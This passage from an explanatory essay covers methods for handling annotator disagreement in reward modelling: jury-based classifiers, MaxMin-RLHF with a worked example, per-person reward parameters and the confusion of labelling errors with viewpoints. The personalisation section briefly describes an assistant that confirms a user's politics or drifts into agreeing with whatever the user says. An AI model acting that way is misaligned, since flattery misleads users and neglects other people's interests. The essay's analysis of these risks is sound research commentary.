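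Gordon and colleagues want operators to choose the jury's composition openly, and argue that people who are often the targets of abuse should have more seats. That is a value judgement, though one many people would share. An operator could also use the same tools to look for a jury that gives the answer they already wanted. Under Coyne's authority model, the operator would need an independent reason for the composition, such as random selection or the public's consent.

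The jurors' votes are also predictions. The people being modelled never read the comment, hear one another's arguments or learn how the system used their votes. Modelling individuals at least avoids treating a group's members as alike, and it fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that traits add little once a model has seen a person's own labels. But if a dataset contains few members of a group, giving that group more seats makes those few people represent the whole group. Gordon and colleagues built a classifier, not a reward model for a chatbot. Someone could use a jury's predicted verdict as a reward, but would then have to decide who sits on the jury for every kind of question.

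### Protecting the worst-served group

Another approach fits a separate reward to each group and trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, works on this principle, as Xu, Santosh and Plank note. In symbols, it chooses the model that maximises

min over groups g of [average r_g(response)],

where r_g is the score that reflects group g's preferences.

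Suppose 90% of users belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, and their scores for two responses are as follows:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average over users | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours A, while the group-protecting rule favours B. That rule would help people who are always in the minority, but in this case nine people each lose three points so that the tenth can gain two.

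The outcome depends on how the developers group users. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are religious groups, but the developers group users by age, and each age group contains the same 90/10 mix. Every age group then scores A at 7.4 and B at 4.9, so the rule chooses A and the religious minority gets no protection. Some methods look for clusters of similar preferences in the labels instead of using demographic groups, but someone still has to decide how many clusters to allow and whether each deserves protection.

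Identifying the worst-off group also raises a technical and moral problem, because developers must put the groups on a common scale, and comparisons made within each group cannot supply one. The zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, so developers could equally well add 10 to all of group 2's scores. Group 1 would then be the worst-served group for both responses, and the rule would switch to A.

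### A reward for each person

The most direct way to keep differences is to let the score depend on the person:

P(person i prefers A) = σ(r_i(A) − r_i(B)).

Developers can train one reward model on all the labels, instead of a separate model for each person, and add a short list of numbers for each annotator. These numbers represent, for instance, how much that person likes brief answers or formal language. If seven annotators prefer A and three prefer B, the model can then score the answers differently for each person rather than fit one shared score to conflicting labels.

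Those numbers have to be estimated from each person's comparisons, and the median annotator made 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. That may be enough to learn whether someone likes lists, but probably not what they want from an answer about assisted dying. New users have made no comparisons. A developer could ask them to describe their preferences first, but in PRISM what people said in advance was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Guessing from a new user's gender or nationality is worse, because it stereotypes people whose preferences differ widely.

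Accurate personalisation has its own dangers. Arzberger and colleagues cite research that links it to filter bubbles and hostility between political camps. An assistant that has learned a user's politics could confirm them in every answer, and the user's approval would count as success. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that seem human. Satisfying each user also does not protect other people's interests.

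In response, Movva and colleagues propose personalising only low-risk features, such as format. Their method makes this practical because it gives each feature its own weight, so a developer could let the weight on headings and lists vary between users and keep the weight on refusals the same for everyone. This would address a good share of ordinary disagreement, since length and format were among the most common causes in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. It would not help with disagreements over values, which would still get one answer for all users. Developers would also need to choose the low-risk features carefully, because a shorter response may omit a warning about side effects, and a warmer tone can turn into agreeing with whatever the user says.

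### Mistakes that look like viewpoints

Every method that preserves disagreement also preserves errors. If two annotators spot a false claim and two miss it, a distributional model will predict a wide spread. A developer who treats every wide spread as a difference in perspective might then train the assistant to present the false claim as one reasonable view. A personalised model could learn that a particular user likes confident falsehoods, and a predicted juror's labels will repeat the misreadings of the annotator they are modelled on.

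Xu, Santosh and Plank define errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, and acknowledge that they are hard to tell from legitimate variation in practice. Developers can't separate the two using the labels alone, but they sometimes can by pointing out a factual error to annotators or repeating the question. Only the contested pairs need checking, so developers could check some of them by hand. They would need the individual labels to know which pairs are contested and which annotators to ask again.
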